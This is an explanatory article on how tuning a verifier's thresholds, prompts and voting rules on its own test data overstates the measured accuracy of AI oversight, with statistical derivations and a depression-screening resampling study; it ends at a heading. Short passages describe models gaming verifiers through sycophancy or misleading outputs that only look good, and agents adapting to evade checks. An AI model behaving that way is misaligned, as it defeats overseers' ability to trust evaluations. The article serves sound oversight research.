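# How tuning parameters after seeing the results overstates the performance of AI oversight

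## What is being tuned when a verifier is scored

Overseeing AI outputs means checking what an AI system produces before somebody relies on it, publishes it or trains another model on it. A *verifier* is the person, second model or combination of the two that does the checking. Researchers test a verifier by running it on outputs whose quality they already know and counting how often it judges them correctly. But nearly every verifier has settings, and researchers may try several, see which does best on the test outputs, and report that result. This is *post-hoc tuning*, which means choosing a setting after seeing results on the same data used to report performance. On average, the reported score is higher than the same settings would achieve on new data of the same kind. Statisticians call the difference *optimism*.

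*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checker built at Google DeepMind that has most of the parts relevant to tuning. It takes one sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, splits it into claims, searches the web for evidence on each claim, and rates the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The rating varies from run to run, so the researchers run the model 50 times per sentence, discard the runs with malformed output (about 33 remain on average), and take the majority verdict. The system's confidence is the share of remaining runs that agree with the majority, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. If the confidence is above 0.62, the model's verdict stands. Otherwise, people recruited online rate the sentence, and their majority decides. The confidence is 0.62 or lower for 280 of the 1,918 test sentences.

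### From a score to a decision

Confidence in this system is a *score*, a number that the verifier attaches to an output before any decision about it. A *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes. The fact-checker uses one number, the share of runs that rate a sentence inaccurate, for two decisions. The model's verdict changes when the share crosses 0.5, and the sentence goes to people when the share is between 0.38 and 0.62.

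In an example with invented numbers, the model alone checks 1,000 sentences, 100 of which are inaccurate. Each sentence's score is the share of runs in which the model rates it inaccurate, and the model flags every sentence whose score reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Inaccurate: flagged / passed | Accurate: flagged / passed | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
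| 0.5 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 810 | 88% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 85 / 15 | 225 / 675 | 76% | 85% | 25% |
| none (flag nothing) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 900 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all outputs that the verifier judges correctly, which is (70 + 810) / 1,000 at a threshold of 0.5. The *detection rate* is the share of bad outputs that it flags, 70 out of 100. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it flags, 90 out of 900.

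Papers use other names for the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and the names depend on which class a paper treats as positive. Many call the detection rate sensitivity or the true positive rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats valid solutions as the positive class, so its "true negative rate" is the detection rate and its "false negative rate" is the false alarm rate.

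The verifier that accepts everything has the best accuracy in the table. Nie and colleagues describe the reverse case in research mathematics, where valid proofs are rare and a verifier that rejects everything scores well. They therefore cap the false alarm rate and look for the highest detection rate within that limit. They also note that moving a threshold only picks a point on the trade-off between the two rates, without making the verifier better at telling good work from bad.

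AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability without any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the scores are grouped into three bands (at least 0.5, between 0.3 and 0.5, and below 0.3), 66,825 pairs are in the right order and 18,450 are tied. Counting each tie as half a correctly ordered pair gives an AUROC of 0.845, where random scores would give 0.5.

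To be used, a verifier needs a good threshold as well as a high AUROC. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studies monitors that reject unreliable predictions by image classifiers, and it points out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find. The standard brute-force search scores every labelled example, sorts the scores, computes a chosen measure of success with the threshold at each position in the sorted list, and keeps the best position. With a thousand distinct scores, the search tries about a thousand thresholds, though it takes a computer an instant and people don't usually think of it as a thousand experiments.

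The measure of success is also a choice. On the table's numbers, flagging nothing gives the highest accuracy. One alternative that Dang and colleagues use is the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of good outputs passed. It is 0.794 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.798 at 0.3, so 0.3 is slightly better by this measure. If the verifier had caught two fewer inaccurate sentences at 0.3, the 0.5 threshold would have scored higher.

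### The other settings

A *tuned parameter* is any setting that somebody chose by comparing results, and the threshold is only the easiest one to describe.

When the judge is a language model, the prompt is usually the next thing to be tuned. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched over judges that compare two answers and choose the better one. Five output formats and four yes-or-no options, such as whether to ask for an explanation first, gave 5 × 2⁴ = 80 prompts. Each prompt could be combined with 56 other settings, made up of seven models, four temperatures (which control how random the model's wording is) and the option of averaging over both orders of the two answers, for 4,480 judges in all. Most searches are smaller. For example, *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, compares 11 judge configurations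 on 402 grading criteria that experts had labelled. Some people use tuned settings without doing any tuning themselves, because *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for judge evaluations, uses the outcome of a large search as its default. This does not harm their results as long as the search used different data from theirs.

The number of votes can also be tuned. The fact-checker uses 50 runs and could use 10 or 200. The rule for combining them matters at least as much. A majority rule flags an output when more than half the runs flag it, while a "pessimistic" rule flags it when any single run does. Suppose each run independently catches a given error 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With eight runs, the pessimistic rule catches the error 94% of the time and wrongly flags 34% of good outputs. The majority rule, which requires five of the eight runs, catches the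 error about 6% of the time and almost never raises a false alarm. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting was close to useless in a preliminary comparison on 300 graded proofs, and drops it from the later experiments for that reason. This may well be the right choice for proofs, but it was based on results, so the voting rule counts as a tuned parameter.

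The confidence below which a person takes over is also a threshold, but it need not be tuned. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives it from costs. Handing a case to a person costs a fixed amount of labour, *c*ₗ. Letting the model act costs *c*_w if the model is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c*_w < *c*ₗ, that is, when *p* > 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w. If a review costs $2 and a mistake costs $20, the person should take over below 0.9. The formula uses no test results, but it requires that a model stating a confidence of 0.9 be right nine times in ten. Language models often fall short of that, so researchers go back to using labelled data. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for example, sets its threshold on a separate set of human labels.

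The least visible setting is the choice of which items count. Jain and colleagues had three trained raters label each test sentence and discarded any sentence that at least one rater thought needed no assessment. In their main unassisted experiment, they used only the first 28 ratings from each participant, to even out differences in speed. They also counted a tied human vote as "inaccurate". These rules are all sensible, but such a rule becomes a tuned parameter if someone computes the result with and without it and keeps the version that looks better. Readers of the finished paper usually can't tell whether that happened.

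### Three jobs for labelled data

Labelled examples can serve three purposes. Researchers use a *training set* to fit the model's internal weights, a *calibration set* to choose the settings, and an *evaluation set* to measure the performance they report. Machine-learning textbooks usually call the calibration set a validation or development set, and some authors swap "validation" and "test", so it is safer to check how a team used each set than to rely on its name.

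In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) keep the data used for fitting separate from the data used for testing. Their system accepts a cheap judge's verdict when that judge is confident and otherwise asks an expensive one. They split the public tasks in a 642-item pilot into 40% and 60% portions and used the smaller portion only to fit thresholds and similar corrections. Another 4,530 items were never used for fitting. They split the data by source question rather than by item, because items built on the same question overlap, and putting them on both sides of the split would leak information.

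Using one dataset for two purposes causes different errors depending on what the purposes are. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, measured the effect of calibrating on training data. The model, Laya, gives a probability for each possible answer, and calibration uses a single fitted number to adjust those probabilities to match how often the model is right. When Nandakishore fitted that number on cases the model had already trained on, the average mismatch on fresh cases was 0.087, compared with 0.024 when the number was fitted on cases it had not trained on. Presumably the model is right more often on cases it has seen, which makes its confidence seem more justified than it is. The study is a single-author preprint that used synthetic cases labelled by another model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, though I would expect the direction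 to.

Using one set for both training and evaluation is the textbook mistake, since a model can score well by memorising. Post-hoc tuning uses one set for both calibration and evaluation, which is an easier mistake to make because the model learns nothing from the test items. Jain and colleagues did this with the fact-checker. They chose 0.62 because accuracy on their 1,918 sentences peaked around that value, then reported accuracy on the same sentences. They list the missing calibration set as a key limitation. The choice of 0.62 may have looked good partly because of a real property of the system and partly because of luck with those particular sentences, and the reported accuracy includes both effects.

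A separate calibration set doesn't guarantee a good threshold, but it means that a bad one can show up in the results. Nandakishore used 200 cases to set a confidence threshold meant to hold errors among accepted answers to 10%, froze it, and found that it missed the target on the 200 cases kept for evaluation.

### Leakage and gaming

Two other faults also make AI evaluations look too good, and people often run them together with post-hoc tuning.

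*Leakage* of test items means that the items, or near copies of them, got into the model's training data. The scores themselves are then wrong, in the sense that the model would not produce such good ones on new material. A tuned threshold leaves the scores alone. Anyone who has them can pick a threshold on other data and recompute the result, and no such repair exists for leakage. Tuning only the threshold also leaves AUROC exactly where it was, while leakage can raise it. (So can tuning the prompt, so an AUROC is not automatically free of optimism.)

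*Gaming* happens in the model that produces the outputs, which change to suit the verifier. If training rewards outputs that graders approve, and the graders can't always tell good work from work that only looks good, training will favour the second kind as well. Jain and colleagues give misleading information and sycophancy as examples. In post-hoc tuning, a researcher changes the verifier's settings to suit a fixed set of outputs, and no model behaves badly.

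Gaming can also cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to set up or test a verifier and the data it receives in use. Shift hurts performance even when calibration and evaluation data are kept separate. Dang and colleagues kept the two sets separate and still got the best results when the calibration set contained examples of the exact kind of threat in the evaluation set. In practice, nobody can count on having such examples. Optimism from post-hoc tuning is a separate problem that appears even if the new data are of exactly the same kind as the old.

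### Why oversight is exposed

Bad outputs are often scarce, and the detection rate depends on them alone. In the table above, it is calculated from 100 sentences, so each sentence moves it by one percentage point, and its standard error is about 4.6 points. The false alarm rate is calculated from 900 sentences and has a standard error of 1 point. A team that tests for rare and serious failures may have a few dozen bad examples, or fewer.

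Getting more labels is expensive because the labellers have to be experts. Each of the 402 criteria in *LifeSearch* needed two or three domain experts, who at first disagreed on 65 of them and had to settle those by discussion. Nie and colleagues observe that AI systems can produce candidate proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI systems approach the ability of the experts who would write them. A team with 300 expert labels may therefore be tempted to use all of them for both tuning and scoring, because splitting them would leave two small, noisy sets.

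In deployment, new outputs arrive without labels, so somebody has to fix the threshold before the verifier sees any of them. Nie and colleagues report detection rates under a false alarm ceiling that they check on the benchmark itself. They say that they set aside the problem of calibrating the threshold, and that a small set of samples could supply one in practice. This is a defensible way to compare verifiers on similar terms. But a laboratory that wants to know how many invalid proofs will reach its experts next month needs the detection rate at a threshold it has already chosen.

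## Why the best of many settings looks better than it is

A verifier whose scores are pure noise shows the effect most clearly, because any apparent success must be luck. Suppose a team gives random scores to *n* outputs, half of them bad, and tries every possible threshold. On new outputs with the same mix, every threshold has a true accuracy of 50%. For example, a threshold that flags 30% of outputs flags 30% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, so it is right about 30% of the bad outputs and 70% of the good ones. But the threshold that does best on the original *n* outputs will usually score above 50% on them, and there is an exact formula for how far above.

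### A worthless score

A threshold above all the suspicion scores flags nothing, so the verifier is right about the *n*/2 good outputs and wrong about the bad ones. Suppose we then lower the threshold past one output at a time, starting with the most suspicious. Each flagged output adds one correct judgement if it is bad and removes one if it is good. After *t* steps, the number of correct judgements is *n*/2 + *S*ₜ, where *S*ₜ is the number of bad outputs flagged minus the number of good ones.

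Because the scores are random, *S*ₜ is a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. It starts at zero and also ends there, because the list has equal numbers of bad and good outputs. If *M* is the highest point the walk reaches, the best threshold has an accuracy of 1/2 + *M*/*n*.

Two bad outputs (B) and two good ones (G) can appear in six equally likely orders. *M* is 2 for BBGG, 1 for BGBG, BGGB and GBBG, and 0 for GBGB and GGBB. Its average is 5/6, so the average reported accuracy is 1/2 + (5/6)/4, or about 71%.

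Nobody can list the orders for 100 outputs, but a trick called reflection counts them. Take a walk that reaches height *k* and ends at zero. From the first moment it touches *k*, turn every later step upside down. The original walk fell by *k* after that moment, so the altered one rises by *k* and ends at 2*k*. The trick also works backwards, because any walk that ends at 2*k* must pass through *k* on the way. So there are exactly as many walks that reach *k* and return to zero as there are walks that end at 2*k*. A walk of *n* steps ends at 2*k* when *n*/2 + *k* of its steps go up, and there are C(*n*, *n*/2 + *k*) ways to place those steps, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*n*, *n*/2) walks that return to zero, all equally likely, which gives

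P(*M* ≥ *k*) = C(*n*, *n*/2 + *k*) / C(*n*, *n*/2).

For four outputs and *k* = 1 this is 4/6, as in the list above. Wei and Dudley (2011) use the same formula in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* to study a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, but their *n* is half of the *n* here. *The scaling limit of fair Peano paths* (2021) shows that reflection also works for walks with other end points.

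The average of *M* is the sum of P(*M* ≥ *k*) over all *k* ≥ 1. The binomial coefficients for a given *n* sum to 2ⁿ and are symmetric around the middle, so the average is ½(2ⁿ/C(*n*, *n*/2) − 1).

| Outputs | True accuracy | Average accuracy of the best threshold | Chance that the best threshold shows 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| 100 | 50% | 56% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | almost none |

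For large *n*, a limit law in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Smirnov test* implies that *M*/√*n* is below *y* with probability 1 − exp(−2*y*²). The average of *M*/√*n* is then about 0.63, so the optimism is about 0.63/√*n*. A team therefore needs four times as many outputs to halve the optimism.

The calculation assumes that the team always flags the high scores. A team that may flag the low ones instead, if that works better, can use the walk's lowest point as well as its highest. Wei and Dudley quote an exact formula for this two-sided case, which Egydio derived by reflection (*On the Distribution of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov D-Statistic*, 1959). With 100 outputs, allowing either direction raises the average best accuracy from about 56% to about 58%.

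The optimism also depends on how many of the outputs are bad. If 10 of the 100 are bad, flagging nothing gives 90% accuracy, and the best threshold averages only 90.1%, because random scores seldom rank enough bad outputs at the top to do better. But a team with so few bad outputs would probably avoid plain accuracy, for the reasons in the previous section. If it instead averages the detection rate and the share of good outputs passed, the worthless score again has a true value of 50%. The optimism is then more than one and a half times as large as with 50 bad and 50 good outputs, because the detection rate depends on only 10 outputs.

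### The general inequality

Random scores are an extreme case, but some optimism arises whenever somebody picks the best of several noisy results. Suppose there are *K* settings with true accuracies *a*₁ to *a*_K, and that each observed accuracy is right on average. Then

average of the highest observed accuracy ≥ highest true accuracy ≥ average true accuracy of the chosen setting.

The first step holds because the highest observed accuracy is never below the observed accuracy of the truly best setting, and that setting's observed accuracy equals its true accuracy on average. The second holds because no setting has a higher true accuracy than the truly best one. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions, and notes that Smith and Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It is more commonly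 called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

The inequality has two gaps, which add up to the optimism. The *overshoot* is the amount by which the reported accuracy exceeds the best setting's true accuracy. The *regret* is the true accuracy lost by not choosing the best setting. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 80% and 78%, and each is tested on its own 200 items. The weaker prompt wins about 31% of the time. On average, the winner's reported accuracy is 80.8% and its true accuracy is 79.4%, so the optimism is 1.4 points, made up of 0.8 points of overshoot and 0.6 of regret. For the worthless score, all thresholds are equally bad, so the regret is zero and the optimism is all overshoot.

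Post-hoc tuning can be a good way to choose a setting even though it is a bad way to report how well that setting performs. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on the estimate attached to it. Choosing the option with the highest estimate should therefore keep regret low, because the choice uses all the data. A team with 300 labels will probably find a better threshold using all 300 than using 150, but it can't then report the accuracy on those 300 as the accuracy to expect.

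*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for automatic prompt search. One question is which prompt looked best on the search items. The other is how well the whole procedure would do on average if somebody reran it with the same budget and used the resulting prompt on fresh data. The last term of the inequality answers the second question. The distinction disappears if there is no search.

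The inequality concerns averages, so a single reported score may still be too low. It also applies to choices other than settings. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) apply it to public leaderboards, where the options are whole models, and estimate that the top scores on 14 benchmarks are too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. They show that if several models are truly tied for first place, the overestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks. If one model is clearly ahead, it shrinks faster, because luck rarely decides the winner. They also note that keeping a benchmark private does not reduce this error, because it comes from sampling noise rather than from anyone having seen the tasks.

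### How the error grows with the number of settings

A simple bound limits the optimism. Let *Z*ₖ be the observed accuracy of setting *k* minus its true accuracy, and suppose that each *Z*ₖ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The optimism is the average *Z* of the chosen setting, which can't exceed the average of the largest *Z*. For any positive number *λ*,

exp(*λ* E[max *Z*]) ≤ E[exp(*λ* max *Z*)] ≤ E[exp(*λZ*₁)] + … + E[exp(*λZ*_K)] = *K* exp(*λ*²*σ*²/2).

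The first step is Jensen's inequality again. The second replaces the largest of *K* positive numbers by their sum, and the third is the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by *λ* gives E[max *Z*] ≤ (ln *K*)/*λ* + *λσ*²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at *λ* = √(2 ln *K*)/*σ*, which gives

optimism ≤ *σ*√(2 ln *K*).

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for a verifier on 200 items, and the true accuracy with each prompt is 80%. Then *σ* is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and √(2 ln 20) is 2.45, so the optimism is at most 6.9 points. The largest of 20 independent standard normal draws averages 1.87, so if the prompts' errors are independent, the optimism is about 5.3 points and the team would report an accuracy of about 85%.

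The logarithm makes the bound grow slowly with the number of settings. Salinas and colleagues' search space held 4,480 judge configurations, and trying that many on the same 200 items would raise the bound from 6.9 to 11.6 points. Cutting the number of settings therefore lowers the bound only a little, unless the team cuts it to a handful. Quadrupling the number of items halves *σ* and therefore the bound.

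Noise matters more when it differs between settings. If a filtering rule keeps only 50 of the 200 items, *σ* doubles to 5.7 points. A team that compares several filtering rules and picks the one with the best accuracy tends to favour rules that leave few items, because their results vary most.

The overstatement is smaller when the settings really do differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives it as (1 − *h*²)*sκ*_K, where *s* is the standard deviation of the measured results, *κ*_K is the average of the largest of *K* standard normal draws, and *h*² is the fraction of a measured advantage that is real on average. If the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary as much as the noise does, *h*² is one half and *s* is 4.0 points. The top prompt then scores about 7.5 points above the average prompt. Half of that is real, so the prompt is 3.7 points better than average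 and its accuracy is overstated by the same amount.

People often tune prompts one change at a time, keeping each change if the measured accuracy rises. This can bias the measured gain even when there is only one candidate change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a change lowers accuracy by *e* and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of *e*. The change is kept only if the noise adds more than *e*, which happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the noise adds 1.53*e* on average. If *e* is one percentage point, the changes that are kept appear to raise accuracy by about half a point but actually lower it by one point.

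### Why neighbouring thresholds cost less than separate prompts

The bound also holds when the settings' errors are correlated, but it can then be far too high. For example, a single verifier tested on 100 outputs has 101 thresholds to try, counting the one that flags nothing. If these were 101 separate worthless prompts, each with a noise of 5 points, the best would show an accuracy of about 62 or 63% on average, whereas the best threshold averages only 56%.

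Moving the threshold past one output changes only one decision, so with 100 outputs accuracy changes by exactly one point. If one threshold scores well by luck, its neighbours do too, so trying them adds little to the overstatement. Luck also has little effect on thresholds near either end of the list, because they flag almost everything or almost nothing, which scores close to 50% in a balanced test.

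Choosing the best of the 101 thresholds produces about as much optimism as choosing the best of five separate worthless prompts. With 1,000 outputs there are 1,001 thresholds, but choosing among them still produces only as much optimism as choosing among five or six prompts, about 2 points. Choosing among 1,001 separate prompts would produce about 5 points. Counting the thresholds in a brute-force search, as the previous section did, therefore overstates how much freedom the search has.

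The classical Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at all thresholds at once. In the sharp version that Wei and Dudley credit to Massart, it implies that with *m* good outputs, the chance that the observed false alarm rate is off by more than *ε* at even one threshold is at most 2 exp(−2*mε*²). With 100 good outputs, the observed rate is therefore within 13.6 percentage points of the true rate at every threshold, with 95% probability. For one threshold fixed in advance, the margin is at most about 10 points. Choosing among all possible thresholds widens the margin by less than half.

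Picking the best threshold usually inflates accuracy even less when the score is informative. Accuracy then falls on both sides of the best threshold, so a threshold far from it is unlikely to look best by chance.

Prompts can also overlap. Suppose the 20 prompts from the earlier example are equally accurate, but any two of them give different verdicts on only 5% of the items, rather than the 32% expected if their errors were independent. The optimism then falls from about 5.3 points to about 2.1. Twenty rewordings of one instruction may well be this similar, while prompts that ask for different kinds of reasoning, or go to different models, probably aren't. The number of settings in a search therefore doesn't predict its optimism well unless we also know how often the settings disagree.

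### Thresholds that meet a false alarm budget

Many teams decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on their labelled data, rather than the one that maximises accuracy. The ceiling that Nie and colleagues check on their benchmark is a limit of this kind.

Suppose a team wants no false alarms on a set of 100 good outputs, so it sets the threshold at their highest score and flags only outputs that score higher. The observed false alarm rate is then zero, however good or bad the verifier is. If all scores are different, one more good output is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 101st among the 101 outputs, so it scores above the other 100 with probability 1/101. The true false alarm rate is therefore about 1% on average.

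A team's true rate depends on how high its top score happened to be. The rate exceeds a value *α* only if all 100 scores miss the top *α* of the distribution of good outputs, which has probability (1 − *α*)¹⁰⁰. The chance that the rate exceeds 1% is therefore 37%. The rate follows a Beta(1, 100) distribution, with a mean of 1/101 and a 95th percentile of about 3%, so one team in twenty would report zero while having a true rate of about 3% or more.

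Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, prove the general version, in which the threshold can be at any position in the sorted list of good outputs. Their formula is exact if the scores are continuous, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) confirms. If scores can tie, as they often do when the score is a count of votes, the formula gives an upper limit on the true rate.

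Tong and colleagues also simulated a 5% limit on the false alarm rate. They drew 1,000 labelled examples, about half of them good, from two overlapping bell curves, and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the good examples raised an alarm. Across 1,000 such datasets, only about half of the chosen thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Averaging the observed rate over five portions of the data (five-fold cross-validation) did no better.

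The average error in that simulation is only about 0.2 percentage points. With 500 good examples, the rule allows 25 false alarms, and the true false alarm rate averages 26/501, or 5.2%. But the rule picks a threshold right at the limit, so noise pushes the true rate above 5% about as often as below it. A reported 5% false alarm rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the true rate is 5% or lower.

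If the team chose the threshold from good outputs alone, the share of bad outputs that the verifier flags is an unbiased estimate of its detection rate at that threshold, because the bad outputs played no part in the choice. The false alarm rate reported with it is still optimistic. If the team then compares 20 prompts under the same budget and keeps the one with the highest detection rate, the reported detection rate becomes optimistic too.

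### Goodhart's law

People often describe this problem as a case of Goodhart's law. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a *proxy*, the thing somebody measures, can make it diverge from the *goal*, the thing they want. For a tuned verifier, the proxy is accuracy on the evaluation set and the goal is accuracy on new outputs.

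- In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and selecting a high proxy also selects for high noise.
- The *extremal* variant occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A verifier's confidence might track its accuracy well between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, and hardly at all above 0.99, where a cautious team puts its threshold.
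- The *causal* variant comes from acting on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Suppose judges tend to write longer explanations for the verdicts they get right, because clear cases give them more to explain. Forcing them to write at length on every case need not make any more verdicts right.
- In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Somebody who wants bad work accepted might learn what a verifier looks for and write outputs that pass.

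Picking the best of several noisy test results is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant model this variant as *M* = *G* + noise, where *M* is the proxy and *G* is the goal. They point out that when *M* is large, *G* is predictably smaller than *M*, even if the noise averages zero over all options. The bound for *K* prompts is based on the same model.

They call this variant unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both can be right. With any inexact measure, the winner will look better than it is on average, but someone who knows how large the noise is compared with the real differences can estimate the excess and subtract it. In the example with 20 varied prompts, that means halving the winner's measured lead. The same prompt still wins, because shrinking every lead by the same fraction doesn't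 change the order.

The harm from heavy selection depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by very large amounts, and that harm is more likely when large differences are frequent. When accuracy is measured on a few hundred independent items, the error rarely exceeds a few standard deviations, so trying more prompts on those items should mostly overstate accuracy and seldom lead to a much worse verifier.

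Precautions that remove the regressional effect can leave extremal effects in place. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts outcomes accurately across the data as a whole, but optimising with it selects the treatment at the far end of the range. The model predicts a large benefit there, while the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the model has the wrong shape at the treatment the optimisation selects. A verifier's test accuracy is less exposed to this error because it is a direct count of right and wrong judgements, but a team that extrapolates from a curve fitted to scores would run the same risk.

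The analogy with Goodhart's law has a limit, and the regressional variant arguably isn't what Goodhart had in mind. He was writing about policy, where people respond to the controls placed on them. Post-hoc tuning overstates performance even when nobody games the measure, and it doesn't change how the verifier's scores relate to the quality of the outputs. The random scores at the start of this section had no such relationship that could collapse, and their best threshold still looked better than chance.

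A team can get an unbiased estimate of a chosen setting's accuracy by testing it on new labelled outputs of the same kind, as long as it doesn't also use those outputs to choose settings. But if an agent is adapting to the verifier, new outputs only measure the verifier's current accuracy, which may fall again as the agent keeps adapting.

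## Resampling studies in which the true accuracy is known

A formula gives the optimism for a verifier whose scores are worthless. When a verifier works, the optimism depends on how much the scores of good and bad outputs overlap, so researchers usually measure it by simulation. They start with a dataset much larger than an ordinary study and treat it as the whole population, so they know the true accuracy at every threshold. Then they draw a small random sample, find the threshold that does best on it, and compare that threshold's accuracy on the sample with its true accuracy. Any one sample may be lucky or unlucky, so they repeat this a thousand times and average the differences to estimate the optimism.

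Medical researchers have done the most careful of these studies, using questionnaires that screen for depression. Such a questionnaire works much like a verifier, and a person with depression corresponds to a bad output. Each person gets a score, and those who reach a threshold get further attention. A slower and more expensive diagnostic interview supplies the correct answer. Sensitivity is again the detection rate, and *specificity* is one minus the false alarm rate.

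### The PHQ-9 study

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) screens for depression with nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled the individual records of 44,503 participants from 100 earlier studies. Interviews had found major depression in 4,541 of them, about 10%. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 participants), which gave them 4,000 simulated studies.

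For each sample, they chose the threshold with the highest *Youden index*:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The Youden index is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A test that does no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, explain the index using the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The best threshold by this index is where the curve has the greatest vertical distance above the diagonal, the line for a test that does no better than chance.

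Levis and colleagues used the Youden index because it is by far the most common choice in depression screening. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) lists several other criteria, including the product of sensitivity and specificity. This product selects the same threshold as their geometric mean, which Dang and colleagues used for AI monitors.

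In the whole population, the index is highest at a threshold of 8, where sensitivity is 80.4% and specificity is 82.0%. Clinicians normally use 10. The thresholds differ partly because the researchers combined studies that used different kinds of interview, and left out the original analysis's statistical weights so that they could treat the samples and the population alike. They advise clinicians to rely on the original analysis. The simulation requires only that the population have a known best threshold.

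The table shows how far the average result in the samples was from the population's values at 8, in percentage points.

| Participants | Expected cases | Sensitivity, tuned threshold | Specificity, tuned threshold | Sensitivity, threshold fixed at 8 | Specificity, threshold fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
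| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

With 100 participants, the tuned threshold's apparent sensitivity averaged 86.8%. A reader would expect the questionnaire to miss about 13 of every 100 people with depression, but at its best threshold it misses nearly 20. Simulation noise doesn't explain this overstatement, which has a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points. With 1,000 participants, the interval is 1.5 to 2.1 points, so the overstatement is small but still present.

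When the researchers used a threshold of 8 in every sample, the average error stayed below one point at every sample size. Theory predicts this for any threshold fixed before seeing the sample, as long as the estimate is compared with the population's value at that same threshold. Fixing the threshold removes the bias but not the noise. A sample of 100 has about ten people with depression, so its sensitivity at a fixed threshold still has a standard error of nearly 13 points.

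### Overshoot and optimism in these figures

Levis and colleagues compared each sample's accuracy with the population's accuracy at the population's best threshold, not at the threshold chosen from the sample. In the previous section's terms, they measured only the overshoot. The optimism also includes the regret from choosing a worse threshold.

The published figures give a lower limit on the optimism in the Youden index as a whole. With 100 participants, the errors in the two rates add up to an overshoot of 7.0 points, and the optimism is at least that large because regret can't be negative. With 1,000 participants, the overshoot is 1.2 points, a drop of almost sixfold. For a worthless score, it would have fallen only about threefold. The difference is probably because larger samples rule out thresholds far from the best one when a score carries real information.

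The individual rates are harder to interpret. The values for specificity are slightly negative because the chosen thresholds often lay below 8, where the true specificity is lower, not because tuning makes researchers overestimate false alarms. A sample's specificity can be lower than the population's value at 8 and still be too high for the threshold that the researchers would go on to use.

This difficulty doesn't arise in samples where the selected threshold happened to be 8, because both sides of the comparison then use the same threshold. Sensitivity was still overestimated on average in those samples.

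### How widely the chosen thresholds scatter

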